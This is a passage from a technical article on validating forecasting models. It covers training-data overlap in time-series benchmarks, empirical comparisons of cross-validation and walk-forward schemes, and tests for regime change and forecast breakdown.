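This result covers one model family and one kind of data. It also measures only the benefit of training on a gauge's own record, since both groups may have gained from data on the same weather. It doesn't contradict the larger effects reported for Moirai, but it shows that finding a test series in the training files doesn't prove that the score is badly inflated.

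### Reporting and detecting overlap

*fev-bench* relies on developers to report which of its datasets they used in training. If a model's training data overlap with a task, Shchur and colleagues replace its score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. Dropping the task for that model alone would mean comparing models on different tasks, and dropping it for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission.

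The substitution removes any direct benefit from the reported overlap, but it also makes the models look more alike. Moirai 2.0 has reported overlap on 28 of the 100 tasks, so more than a quarter of its result comes from Chronos-Bolt. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai 2.0 and the ten tasks on which any other model had reported overlap, the ranking of the remaining models did not change. This is reassuring about the reported cases, but it does not rule out unreported overlap or indirect leakage.

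Overlap is hard to detect without the developers' help. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSFMAudit* that a series can reappear under another name or at another scale. For instance, one electricity dataset in a popular archive is part of another with every value divided by 1,000. An unusually low error is weak evidence of overlap, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has never trained on it.

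Li and colleagues instead train the model briefly on the suspect dataset. If it improves quickly while its parameters barely change, they take this as a sign that the dataset was in the original training data. Because a model may also improve quickly on an easy dataset, they compare the result with that of similar models that have not trained on the data. Their method outperformed ten others in tests on six models, but the tests relied on the developers' published lists of training data, which may be incomplete.

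Yang and colleagues tested the parameter-change signal on their rainfall records, along with four scores based on the model's loss. All five detected planted copies, but none could distinguish the gauges in the training data from the others. The methods may therefore work only when a model has trained on the same data many times. Li and colleagues also look for whole datasets, which should be easier to detect than individual stretches of a series. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) takes a whole-dataset approach for models that work with tables.

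### Withheld data and forecasts made in advance

Organisers of forecasting competitions often keep the test data secret, which prevents direct leakage. Shchur and colleagues note that organisers must also limit the number of submissions, and that competitors can't see which series their model forecasts badly. Secrecy doesn't prevent indirect leakage, because the events in the test data have already happened and a model may have trained on related series from the same months.

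The only complete protection against leakage is to make the forecast before the outcome exists. *TS-Arena* does this in rounds. Participants receive data up to the present and must submit their forecasts before the next value arrives, within 15 minutes for some series. The platform scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

Forecasts made in advance take time to score, so new models have few scores and uncertain ratings. The test is also narrow, since *TS-Arena* started with 186 series, all about energy, and provides no additional inputs such as weather. Its first published results came from a backtest on 2025 data that included each model only from its release date. The models cannot have trained on data from after their release, but the forecasts were not yet being made in advance.

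Forecasts made before the outcomes exist are easy to confuse with forecasts made later for past dates. *Impermanent* requires the first kind, but its first monthly forecast origin is 1 October 2025, more than two weeks before the release of Chronos-2, one of the models it tests. Chronos-2's first monthly forecast must therefore have been made after its origin. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which compares forecasts of the carbon emissions from Nordic electricity, separates the two. Its main test uses data from after the models' release but makes the forecasts later. A separate log records forecasts issued a few hours after each origin, when most of the 96 hours they cover are still to come.

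Testing on data from after a model's release is a good compromise for estimating its future error, but a poor way to measure how much leakage inflated an earlier score, because the new period may be easier or harder to predict. In the rainfall study, later records were easier to predict than earlier ones, and this difference was about twice as large as the difference between gauges in Chronos's training data and other gauges.

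The shop would need four years to complete 46 three-month forecasts made in advance. If it wants to use a pretrained model whose training data end at month 108, it can test the model immediately from origins 108 to 117, but this gives ten forecasts instead of 46. It can also start saving every forecast it issues, together with the data available that day. This takes almost no effort and catches leaks that the forecaster has not thought of.

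## Which scheme best predicts future error

A validation scheme can estimate future error poorly even if it leaks nothing. Researchers therefore test schemes by holding out the last part of a series and calculating each scheme's estimate error, which is its estimate minus the model's error on the held-out part.

Some researchers summarise these errors over many series by averaging their squares, so a few large errors count heavily. Others rank the schemes on each series by the size of their error and average the ranks, which stops one erratic series from dominating the result.

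### Early experiments

The first experiments, such as the one by Bergmeir and Benítez described earlier, favoured cross-validation. In *On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation*, Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez studied forecasts of whether a series will rise or fall. They also found that blocked cross-validation gave more precise estimates, because it uses all the data. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo later gave a theoretical argument for using cross-validation with stationary autoregressions. But these studies compared cross-validation with a single test period, and Schnaubelt notes that the 2012 experiments were limited to stationary series.

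*How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues, 2018) compared six schemes on about 1.4 million tweets in 13 languages. Native speakers had labelled each tweet negative, neutral or positive. For each language, the researchers trained a classifier on the first 10,000 tweets, then the first 20,000 and so on, each time measuring its true performance on the next 10,000. This gave 138 comparisons.

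On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 is chance, the true scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.55. Random cross-validation overestimated the score by a median of 0.046, while the better of two blocked versions overestimated it by 0.009. Three walk-forward schemes underestimated it by 0.020 to 0.031. Blocked cross-validation was significantly more accurate than random, but the best blocked and walk-forward schemes did not differ significantly.

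In *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data*, Oliveira and colleagues found that both cross-validation and time-ordered tests give useful error estimates for data that vary over space as well as time. Their results suggest that blocking helps correct cross-validation's tendency to underestimate error. Time-ordered tests could be very sensitive to the size of the test set.

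### A comparison on 174 real series

Cerqueira and colleagues also used real series in addition to the simulations described earlier, with 62 in the 2019 version of their study and 174 in the version published in 2020.

The 174 series came from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology. Each had at least 500 values, and the researchers cut the longest to 4,000. They ran eleven schemes on the first 70 percent of each series and measured the true error of one-step forecasts on the last 30 percent. They did this with three models: a set of regression rules, a random forest and a regularised linear regression.

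They also tested each series for stationarity. The test breaks a series' variation down by time scale and checks whether any component changes over time. It found significant changes in 77 series and none in the other 97, although this does not prove that those 97 are stationary.

| Series | Best in 2019 | Best in 2020 | Worst in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Random cross-validation, then repeated holdout (31 series) | Blocked cross-validation, with or without a gap (97 series) | Random and modified cross-validation |
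| Non-stationary | Last-block and repeated holdout (31 series) | Repeated holdout, then blocked cross-validation (77 series) | Random cross-validation |

For stationary series, random cross-validation went from best in 2019 to one of the worst in 2020. Chance may explain much of this change. If eleven schemes were equally good, the difference between two schemes' average ranks would have a standard error of about 0.8 places over 31 independent series and 0.5 over 97, so the 2020 result is more reliable. For non-stationary series, repeated holdout does well and random cross-validation does badly in both versions.

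The 2020 version also tested whether the differences were large enough to matter, counting any within 2.5 percent as a tie. On stationary series, repeated holdout was more likely to win than lose against every scheme except the two blocked ones. On non-stationary series, it was significantly better than all the others.

Repeated holdout's advantage over walk-forward validation may have little to do with its random origins. It trained on 60 percent of the available data and tested on the next 10 percent, so every test fell in the last 40 percent. The expanding window started with only a tenth of the data. If the initial window is a share w of the data and m test blocks follow, *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* gives the average training share, before any gap, as

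1 − (m + 1)(1 − w)/(2m).

With w = 0.1 and m = 9, the average is 50 percent. An expanding window that started later, like the shop's, would have larger training sets and more recent test sets, so it might do as well as repeated holdout.

Most schemes in the 2020 version tended to overestimate the error. The exceptions were random cross-validation, modified cross-validation, and the two schemes that test and then train on one row at a time. Those last two were optimistic probably because they updated the model after every row, whereas the final model received no updates during the hidden period.

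No scheme was best for every series, and the ranks varied widely between series. Cerqueira and colleagues tried to use decision trees to predict the best scheme from a series' characteristics. The 2019 tree split first on a measure of how fast the series' moving averages were changing, and the 2020 tree split first on kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. Neither tree seems a safe guide to choosing a scheme.

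### Controlled change

With real series, nobody knows exactly what changed or when. Schnaubelt therefore used the autoregressive equation introduced at the start to generate artificial series in which he controlled the change. Each series had 10,000 values. He ran eight schemes on the first 8,000 and measured the true error on the last 2,000, repeating this 1,000 times for each of eleven processes.

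The cross-validation and walk-forward schemes had ten folds, and the walk-forward models started with 40 percent of the available data. The models were linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with ten hidden neurons, and all three took five lags as inputs.

Schnaubelt measured error as the share of variance that the forecasts leave unexplained, which is the sum of squared forecast errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the actual values from their mean. If a scheme predicts 65 percent and the true figure is 70, the estimate error is −5 percentage points.

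The table shows the typical size of the estimate error for linear regression, in percentage points. Each figure is the square root of Schnaubelt's mean squared estimate error, so his 0.026 for random cross-validation when the series mean jumps becomes 16.1 points.

| Scheme | Stationary | Mean jumps | Coefficients shrink by 10% | Coefficients drift at random | Coefficients follow a wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
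| Random cross-validation | 1.8 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 16.1 | 5.3 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 1.8 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| Expanding window | 1.9 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| Sliding window | 1.9 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| Rolling origin | 2.0 | 12.4 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 5.8 |
| Last 30 percent | 2.1 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| Last 10 percent | 3.0 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 7.0 |

The eighth scheme, blocked cross-validation with a five-row gap, matched the version without a gap to within 0.1 point. This is unsurprising with 800 rows in each held-out block, and it gives little evidence about the effect of gaps in a short series.

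On the stationary series, cross-validation was slightly better than walk-forward validation. It was also the best scheme when the coefficients rose and fell in a wave, since old data may then resemble the future as closely as recent data does. When the coefficients drifted at random, a single test on the last 10 percent of the data was best, although it was the worst on stationary series.

The schemes ranked similarly for all three models, except that the sliding window did worse with the random forest, which gained the most from extra training data. When the models predicted only whether the series would rise or fall, the schemes differed less.

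### How the error measure affects these results

The large errors of random cross-validation on series with a jumping mean probably come partly from the error measure. Suppose a series varies around its current level with a variance of 2, and the forecast errors have a variance of 1. In a short test block where the level stays the same, the forecasts leave half the variance unexplained. If changes in level add 1 to the variance over the whole record, a random fold drawn from that record has a variance of 3. The same forecast errors then leave only a third of the variance unexplained, so the model looks better although its forecasts are no more accurate.

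Schnaubelt's figures fit this explanation. When the mean jumped, the four schemes whose test blocks had at most 800 rows had errors of 10.4 to 10.6 points. The rolling origin and the test on the last 30 percent, which cover longer periods, had errors of 12.4 and 12.8. Random cross-validation, whose folds each span the whole record, had the largest error. A forecaster who uses RMSE should therefore not expect the same gap between random and blocked cross-validation.

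When the variance changes, the measure has the opposite effect and hides a problem. In one process, the variance of the shocks fell steadily by 99 percent over the record. Blocked cross-validation gave the best estimates, with a typical error of 1.9 points. But the unexplained share barely changes when the whole series becomes less variable, whereas RMSE falls. With these settings, a cross-validated RMSE would be about four times the future RMSE, while an RMSE from the last 10 percent of the record would be about a third too high.

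### Loss from change and loss from limited data

Schnaubelt explains his results with an approximation for a first-order autoregression, yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + σεₜ. Suppose φ has one value, φ_old, in the training data and another, φ_new, in the test data. A model fitted to n old rows produces an estimate of φ, written φ̂. Its expected squared error on the new data is

σ² + (φ_new − φ̂)² V

where V is the variance of the new series. If φ̂ is right on average for the old data, (φ_new − φ̂)² averages (φ_new − φ_old)² plus the variance of φ̂, which is about (1 − φ_old²)/n. Dividing the squared error by V and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of variance that the model explains:

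explained share ≈ φ_new² − (φ_new − φ_old)² − (1 − φ_old²)/n

A model with the exact new coefficient would explain φ_new². The next term is the loss from change, and the last is the loss from limited data. Schnaubelt's full formula also corrects for curvature in how the process changes within the training period.

If φ moves from 0.6 to 0.4, a forecast using the exact new coefficient would explain 0.16 of the variance. The change in φ lowers that share by 0.04, and estimating the coefficient from n old rows lowers it by roughly another 0.64/n. The two losses are equal at n = 16, although the approximation 0.64/n is rough for so small a sample. With 64 rows, the loss from limited data falls to 0.01. With 1,000 it almost disappears, but the 0.04 remains, so no amount of old data can raise the explained share above 0.12.

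The same reasoning can suggest how long a sliding window should be. Suppose φ starts near 0.6 and falls by a small amount d with each row, and the model trains on the latest n rows. Those rows are on average n/2 rows old, so change costs about (dn/2)² and limited data cost about 0.64/n. The total is smallest when

n³ = 2 × 0.64/d².

If φ falls by 0.2 over 100 months, d is 0.002 and the best window is about 68 rows. Limited data adds roughly seven times as much error to a regression with seven coefficients, which raises the best window to about 131 rows. That is longer than the shop's record, so the shop should use all its data even though the oldest rows are slightly out of date.

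### Recent test data

Schnaubelt uses the two losses to explain why the best scheme varies. Cross-validation trains on more rows, which reduces the loss from limited data. Walk-forward validation keeps the training and test data closer in time, which can reduce the loss from change in the series.

However, both losses are tiny in his experiment with steadily shrinking coefficients. If φ starts at 0.6 and falls by 10 percent over the record, it averages 0.576 in the first 8,000 values and 0.546 in the last 2,000. The loss from change is then less than 0.1 percentage point. With 3,200 training rows, the smallest number he used, the loss from limited data is even smaller.

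Only φ_new², the most that any model could explain, changes substantially. It falls from about 33 percent in the middle of the first 8,000 values to 30 percent in the hidden period. A scheme that tests mostly on old data misses this decline.

The table compares each scheme's bias for linear regression with the average age of its test data, measured from the middle of the hidden period.

| Scheme | Average age of test data (steps) | Bias (percentage points) |
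|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 5,000 | −3.2 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 5,000 | −3.0 |
| Expanding and sliding windows | 3,400 | −1.8 |
| Rolling origin | 2,320 | −1.5 |
| Last 30 percent | 2,200 | −1.5 |
| Last 10 percent | 1,400 | −0.8 |

The bias is almost proportional to the age of the test data, at roughly 0.6 points per 1,000 steps, so the recency of the test rows seems to matter more here than the order of training and testing. A forecaster who suspects a gradual change could give later folds more weight, as the rolling origin does automatically, but this leaves fewer effective test rows and so increases the variance.

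Schnaubelt separated bias from variance for nine processes. In six of them, the squared bias was at most about 5 percent of the variance. The exceptions were the process with steadily shrinking coefficients and the two with a moving mean.

### How much change and how much data

To find out when the ranking changes, Schnaubelt varied the total decline in the coefficients from 0 to 30 percent and kept the length at 10,000 values. For linear regression, he found three ranges:

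- **Below about 6 percent:** cross-validation and walk-forward validation had similar errors, and a single test on the last 10 percent was worse.
- **Between about 6 and 18 percent:** the expanding window and rolling origin were best.
- **Above about 18 percent:** the test on the last 10 percent was best.

The upper boundary comes from the tradeoff between bias and variance. At a decline of 10 percent, the rolling origin has nearly twice the bias of the last-10-percent test but only slightly more than half its variance. If the biases grow in proportion to the decline and the variances stay the same, the two schemes have equal mean squared errors at a decline of 18 percent.

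These boundaries depend on the task. When the model predicted only the direction of movement, cross-validation and walk-forward validation did not clearly differ until the decline reached about 15 percent.

Schnaubelt then fixed the decline at 10 percent and varied the length of the series from 250 to 50,000 values. Cross-validation, especially the blocked form, was best for series with fewer than about 2,000 values. Walk-forward validation did better than cross-validation on longer series, and the last-10-percent test was best for the longest. A longer series reduces the errors due to chance, while the bias from the 10 percent decline stays about the same.

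Cerqueira and colleagues found no such effect in their 2020 version. When they increased the data available to the schemes from 100 to 900 values on 90 of the real series, the ranking stayed about the same. But all these lengths are below Schnaubelt's threshold of 2,000, so the results don't conflict. Also, a longer series in Schnaubelt's experiment contains more observations of the same total change, whereas a longer real record covers more time and may include more change.

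The shop's 120 months are far below the threshold, which supports blocked cross-validation if any change is mild. This support is weak because Schnaubelt's shortest series had more than twice as many values, and his threshold applies to a decline of 10 percent, a much smaller change than a jump in average sales from 100 to 130.

### A test on S&P 500 shares

Schnaubelt repeated the comparison on daily returns of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015. Each of 1,000 runs used a random period of about five years and 250 random shares. The models predicted whether a share would beat that day's median return, using its returns over periods of up to 240 days.

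The rolling origin gave the most accurate estimates for all three kinds of model, and random cross-validation gave the least accurate. Random cross-validation underestimated the random forest's error rate by 0.89 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for the rolling origin. For logistic regression, the biases were 0.50 points with random cross-validation and 0.19 with the rolling origin.

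These numbers are small, but they matter because such models offer only a small advantage. Schnaubelt puts the typical accuracy for this kind of task at about 54 percent, only 4 points better than guessing. A bias of 0.89 points would therefore make the forest's advantage look more than a fifth larger than it is. Leakage between related shares may explain part of the bias, since a random split can put same-day data from two similar companies on opposite sides of the split.

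The 1,000 runs are not independent tests, because they reuse the same booms and crashes many times. The data cover less than 26 years, enough for only five separate five-year periods.

### Choosing a model

A scheme that estimates error badly can still select a good model. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) tested this on 3,111 real series, most of them daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. It used each of ten schemes to choose among 50 models based on the first 70 percent of a series, then compared the chosen model's RMSE on the last 30 percent with that of the model that turned out to be best.

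The schemes picked the best model only 7 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a random choice. But many of the 50 models were the same method with slightly different settings, so missing the best one usually added little error. The table shows the median percentage by which the chosen model's RMSE exceeded the best model's, counting a correct choice as zero.

| Scheme | All series | Under 1,000 values | Over 1,000 values |
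|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| Random cross-validation | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| Sliding window | 0.34 | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Last-block holdout | 0.58 | 2.25 | 0.51 |

Random cross-validation was almost as good as the best schemes for choosing models, even though it estimated their errors poorly. Repeated holdout gave the best error estimates on non-stationary series but was slightly worse for choosing models. Last-block holdout was clearly the worst for this purpose, probably because it relies on a single test period. The sliding window was handicapped by training on only a tenth of the data at a time, so its result is not a fair test of longer windows.

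The medians are reassuring, but every scheme sometimes led to the selection of a model with much higher future error than the best one. The study also did not separate stationary from non-stationary series. If most of the series changed little, or if change affected all 50 models alike, the results would hide the cases where the choice of scheme matters most.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares also tried leaving out the earliest 40 percent of the expanding-window folds, whose models have the least training data. They report that this improved model selection on short series. It did so only when they averaged the models' ranks across folds, with the median loss falling from 1.44 to 1.30 percent. When they averaged the errors, as is usual, the median loss was 1.39 percent with or without the early folds. On longer series, leaving out the early folds made selection slightly worse.

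### Deep neural networks

These comparisons of random, blocked and walk-forward validation used small models, with at most 20 hidden neurons in the neural networks. The results could differ for deep networks because they need more data and can fit much finer detail in neighbouring rows.

*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports the closest recent experiment with deep networks, but it addresses a different question. It compares the usual split by time with schemes that also hold out whole series, so that the model trains on the past of some series and forecasts the future of others. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque trained ten kinds of neural network on 11 datasets containing 5,776 series. They hid 30 percent of the series until the final test to imitate a business that keeps adding products.

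They measured each model's error relative to that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. The time split estimated this relative error most accurately. Its estimates were off by 0.109 on average, compared with 0.120 to 0.141 for the schemes that held out series. But the models selected using the time split had the highest average error in the final test, at 0.883 compared with 0.857 to 0.877 for the others.

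Most of the difference in the final test comes from one small dataset of 21 weather series. Without it, the average error is 0.859 for the time split and 0.852 for a single split that holds out 30 percent of the series. When the final test contained only series that had been available for training, the time split gave the best error estimates and the best choice of models. Holding out whole series therefore seems sensible when the model must forecast new ones, and splitting only by time seems sensible otherwise.

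All the schemes in this experiment trained on the past and tested on the future, so it does not show how random or blocked cross-validation would perform with deep networks. The LSTM study by Albelali and Ahmed does not show this either, because they compared leaky scores with clean ones, not with the error on a later period. The 2026 icebreaker study did compare scores with later error, but it covered only one ship and did not include past fuel use among the inputs.

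### Other gaps in the evidence

The main experiments by Cerqueira and colleagues and by Schnaubelt tested only one-step forecasts from past values of the series. At longer horizons, forecast errors share shocks and outside inputs may matter more, so the ranking of the schemes could change. These experiments therefore did not cover forecasts like the shop's three-month ones.

These experiments also trained the final model only once, before a hidden period that could be 30 percent of the series. Gradual change would affect a model less if it were retrained every month, and a walk-forward test with the same schedule might then predict its error better than these results suggest. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison and retraining the final model at regular intervals during the hidden period.

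Most of the artificial changes also resembled earlier changes in the data available to the schemes. The coefficients that shrank in the hidden period had been shrinking all along, and a mean that jumped had usually jumped before. The results therefore provide little evidence about changes with no precedent in the data.

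## What validation cannot show about regime change

Suppose two shops have identical sales records up to month 120. In both, monthly sales vary independently around the same level with a variance of 1, and the forecaster always predicts that level. After month 120, the level stays the same in the first shop and rises by 4 in the second. The forecast then has a mean squared error of 1 in the first shop and 17 in the second, because the squared shift adds 16 to the variance of 1.

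A validation score is calculated from past data. Suppose two shops have identical records until today, but the same model's future error will be 1 for the first shop and 17 for the second. Any validation scheme will give both shops the same score, whatever its folds, gaps or weights. A score of 1 is right for the first shop but 16 too low for the second. A score of 9 is wrong by 8 for both, which is the smallest worst-case error possible. Longer records would not help, because they could also match until today and differ afterwards.

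The record is not enough to choose a model, as in the earlier comparison of the naive forecast with the long-run average. Once the naive forecast has a month at the new level to repeat, its mean squared error is 2 in both shops, which is higher than the fixed forecast's error in the first shop and lower in the second.

If q is the probability that the level will have shifted by the time the shop uses the forecast, the fixed forecast has an expected squared error of 1 + 16q. The naive forecast is better if q is more than about one in sixteen. The shop cannot estimate q from the two validation scores, 1 and 2.

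Validation can still be useful. Assuming that the series is stationary rules out the second future, and a score of 1 is then a good estimate. But the forecaster has to defend that assumption with knowledge from outside the record, such as whether a competitor plans to open nearby.

### When past changes help predict the next

The main objection is that regime changes recur, so past changes are evidence about the next one. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) describes a method by Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann that treats breaks as random events and uses past breaks to estimate the number, size and timing of future ones.

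This answers the two-futures argument well if the record contains several changes and the next one resembles them, but neither condition is easy to meet. Suppose the shop's level shifted three times in 120 months, and that shifts arrive at random at a constant rate. A 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from one shift every 14 months to one every 194. That range puts the probability of at least one shift in the next year between 6 and 58 percent.

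Although this range is wide, nearly all of it lies above one in sixteen, so the shop should prefer the naive forecast if the next shift is also about 4. If the record had no shifts, the same calculation could not rule out a rate of zero.

The next regime change may be unlike earlier ones. Rossi cites Ng and Wright, who studied the 2007–09 recession in the United States and found that the predictors that would have helped during the crisis differed from those that helped in normal times. In finance, forecasters can cause the change themselves. Once a method succeeds, other investors adopt it and prices adjust. Some trading rules stopped working shortly after they were published.

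### What an average hides

Walk-forward validation shows how a model performed through the changes in the record, but the average score can hide this. If nine folds have a mean squared error of 1 and one has an error of 11, the average is 2, the same as for a model with an error of 2 in every fold. The first model is better in calm periods and much worse in a bad one. Plotting the errors by forecast origin shows the difference.

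The plot also shows how fast a model recovers. Suppose the level shifts by 4 after 96 stable months, and the shop retrains every month and forecasts the next month as the average of its training data. The table shows how much the shift adds to the expected squared error.

| Months of data at the new level | 12-month sliding window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 15.0 |
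| 6 | 4 | 14.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 13.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 12.6 |

For this model, each entry is the same fraction of the initial loss whatever the size of the shift. The forecaster can therefore measure how quickly the model recovers by adding an artificial shift to the record and repeating the test, without waiting for a real change. This shows what would happen after a lasting shift in the level, but not how likely such a shift is. Other kinds of change, such as a weaker link between one month and the next, need their own tests.

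Rossi argues that when performance changes over time, local measures are more appropriate than averages. In her example, inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and too high for long afterwards, so the errors nearly cancelled. A standard test did not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts had no systematic error, with p-values of about 0.8. A version that repeated the test in a moving window of forecasts did reject it.

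The fluctuation test applies the same idea to comparing two models. It averages the difference between their squared errors over a moving window, divides by a standard error, and takes the largest value over all windows. The critical value is higher than usual to allow for the search over windows. Over the whole period from 1973, a model based on interest rates forecast the pound–dollar exchange rate slightly worse than a random walk, but in the mid-1980s it forecast better.

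The test assumes that the differences in squared error do not drift without limit, and it needs many forecasts. The shop's 46 forecasts contain fewer than four separate 12-month windows.

Rossi shows that a change in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its accuracy, so testing for the first is no substitute for testing for the second. Suppose sales equal β times a predictor plus noise, and a model ignores the predictor. Its mean squared error is the noise variance plus β² times the predictor's variance. If β = 1 and both variances are 1, the error is 2. If the predictor's variance rises to 9, the error rises to 10 although β has not changed. A change in β can also leave the error unchanged, if an opposite change in the noise variance offsets the change in β² times the predictor's variance.

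The errors from successive folds also form a time series, which the forecaster can extrapolate instead of averaging. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) does this with benchmark scores of language models. Averaging all past scores predicted the next period's score substantially worse than methods that accounted for time. Forecast errors may not trend as benchmark scores do, but the result is a reason to examine the errors in fold order before averaging them.

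### Holding out a regime

If a forecaster can divide the record into regimes, they can hold out each one in turn and train on the others. Suppose a series has had three equally long regimes with levels of 0, 2 and 4, and the model predicts the average of its training data. With a noise variance of 1, the model's mean squared error is 10 when the forecaster holds out the lowest or highest regime, and 1 when they hold out the middle one.

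Holding out one regime at a time shows how the model performs in conditions it has not trained on. Ordinary cross-validation would hide this by including part of every regime in the training data. The result carries over to the future only if the next regime differs from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other. When the test holds out an early regime, it also trains the model on later data. Three regimes yield only three results, however many months each one lasts.

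Drawing the regime boundaries with hindsight is a greater danger. In the earlier example, where average sales jump from 100 to 130 after month 90, the boundary is obvious by month 120, but at the end of month 91 the forecaster has only one unusual figure, which could be a one-off order. A walk-forward test that starts a new training window at month 91 gives the model information that nobody had yet, so the model appears to recover faster than it would have.

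In hindsight, a forecaster may also be tempted to exclude a bad period as exceptional. Dropping the worst of the ten folds in the earlier example cuts the average error from 2 to 1. If the forecaster puts the boundary between regimes wherever the errors before and after differ most, even a stationary series will seem to have two regimes.

A rule for marking regime boundaries is safer if it is fixed in advance and uses only the data available at each origin. For example, the rule could declare a new regime after three consecutive errors above a set size. A dated outside event, such as a change in the law, can also mark a boundary if people knew about it at the time. In either case, the report should include the errors from every regime.

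### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as a model performing significantly worse on later data than on the data used to fit it. For each forecast, they calculate a surprise loss:

surprise loss = loss on the new value − average loss on the training data.

They average this over n forecasts, multiply by √n and divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that allows for correlated losses. If nothing has changed, the result is approximately standard normal, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5 percent level.

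Ordinary overfitting causes some of the surprise loss. For a linear regression with k coefficients and m training rows, the expected surprise loss in a stable series is about 2k/m of the noise variance. The shop's seven-coefficient regression, trained on 64 rows, would therefore do 22 percent worse on new data than on its training data even without a regime change. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this amount from the surprise loss.

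The test assumes that there are many training rows and many forecasts, and that dependence between observations fades with time, which rules out a random walk. In simulations, the uncorrected test was reliable with at least 100 training rows and 100 forecasts. With only 50 training rows it gave too many false positives, and the correction removed most of the excess. The shop has 64 training rows in its first fold and 46 forecasts, so it should treat the result with caution.

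One strength of the test is that an unusual predictor does not by itself trigger it. Giacomini and Rossi simulated inflation from real US unemployment figures, keeping the coefficients constant. A standard test for breaks in the coefficients detected a break every time, while their test correctly indicated that the forecasts were reliable.

Detection can be slow, however. Suppose the noise is normal with a variance of 1, and the level shifts by 0.5, which raises the mean squared error of a fixed forecast from 1 to 1.25. The test would need about 130 forecasts, or nearly 11 years of monthly data, to have roughly an even chance of detecting this. A one-sided test in the right direction, applied to the errors instead of their squares, would need only about 11 forecasts. Rossi notes the same general difficulty, that a break is hardest to detect at the end of the record, where knowing about it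 would be most useful.

A significant result does not necessarily mean the model needs replacing. The noise may have become more variable, as in the earlier case where σ triples, and then the forecaster may only need to widen any intervals around the forecasts.

Giacomini and Rossi also try to predict breakdowns by regressing the surprise losses on information available when the forecast was made. For a model that predicts US inflation from unemployment, inflation volatility and changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour helped predict breakdowns. But this method still assumes recurrence, because the warning signs must keep the same relation to breakdowns in the future.

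### Choosing the training window after a break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that including data from before a known break can improve forecasts, although the usual advice is to train only on data from after it. The older data reduce the error from having limited data but add error because the series has changed.

For a model that predicts the average of its training data, suppose the window contains v₁ months from before a shift of size δ and v₂ months from after it. With a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error exceeds the noise by

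δ² (v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² + 1/(v₁ + v₂).

Six months after a shift of 0.5, using only the new data gives an excess of 0.167. Adding three old months reduces it to 0.139, and adding many more eventually raises it to 0.25. After a shift of 4, adding even one old month raises the excess from 0.167 to 0.47. Old data are therefore most useful when the break is small and recent. They are also more useful if the noise was smaller before the break.

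The forecaster rarely knows the date or size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest choosing the window that forecasts the most recent observations best, or averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths. Rossi reports that averaging did well in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, especially when the break was small and hard to detect. They also recommend a minimum window of at least two or three times the number of coefficients, or 14 to 21 rows for the shop's regression.

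Pesaran and Timmermann's main theory assumes that the predictors are independent of all past and future noise, which is false when the inputs are past values of the series. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows that in that case the best window depends on the direction of the break as well as its size. More importantly, they assume that no new break occurs at the moment of the forecast. The method helps a model adapt to the last break, but the record still fits both futures after month 120 equally well.

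The exchange-rate studies that Inoue and Rossi review used windows ranging from 42 quarterly to 216 monthly observations, usually without reporting results for other lengths. Inoue and Rossi's tests compare the models at every window length from 15 to 85 percent of the sample, then take either the largest result or the average, using critical values that account for trying many lengths.

Applying this approach to exchange rates produced stronger evidence for economic models than earlier studies had found, in several cases with short windows. The tests are robust to the choice of window, but not to every kind of change. When neither model is a special case of the other, the tests rely on the assumption that the data are stationary if the models are equally accurate.

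### French electricity demand in 2020

The first COVID-19 lockdown is a well-documented change that could not have been predicted from earlier data. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) trained models on French electricity demand from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested them up to June 2020. They started with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves for influences such as temperature and time of year, and included demand from one day and one week earlier as inputs. GAMs were the main forecasting tool at EDF, the French electricity company where the three researchers worked.

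The table shows the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error as a percentage of actual demand.

| Model | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM with fixed coefficients | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM updated after each observation | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| The same, allowing a jump on 16 March | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
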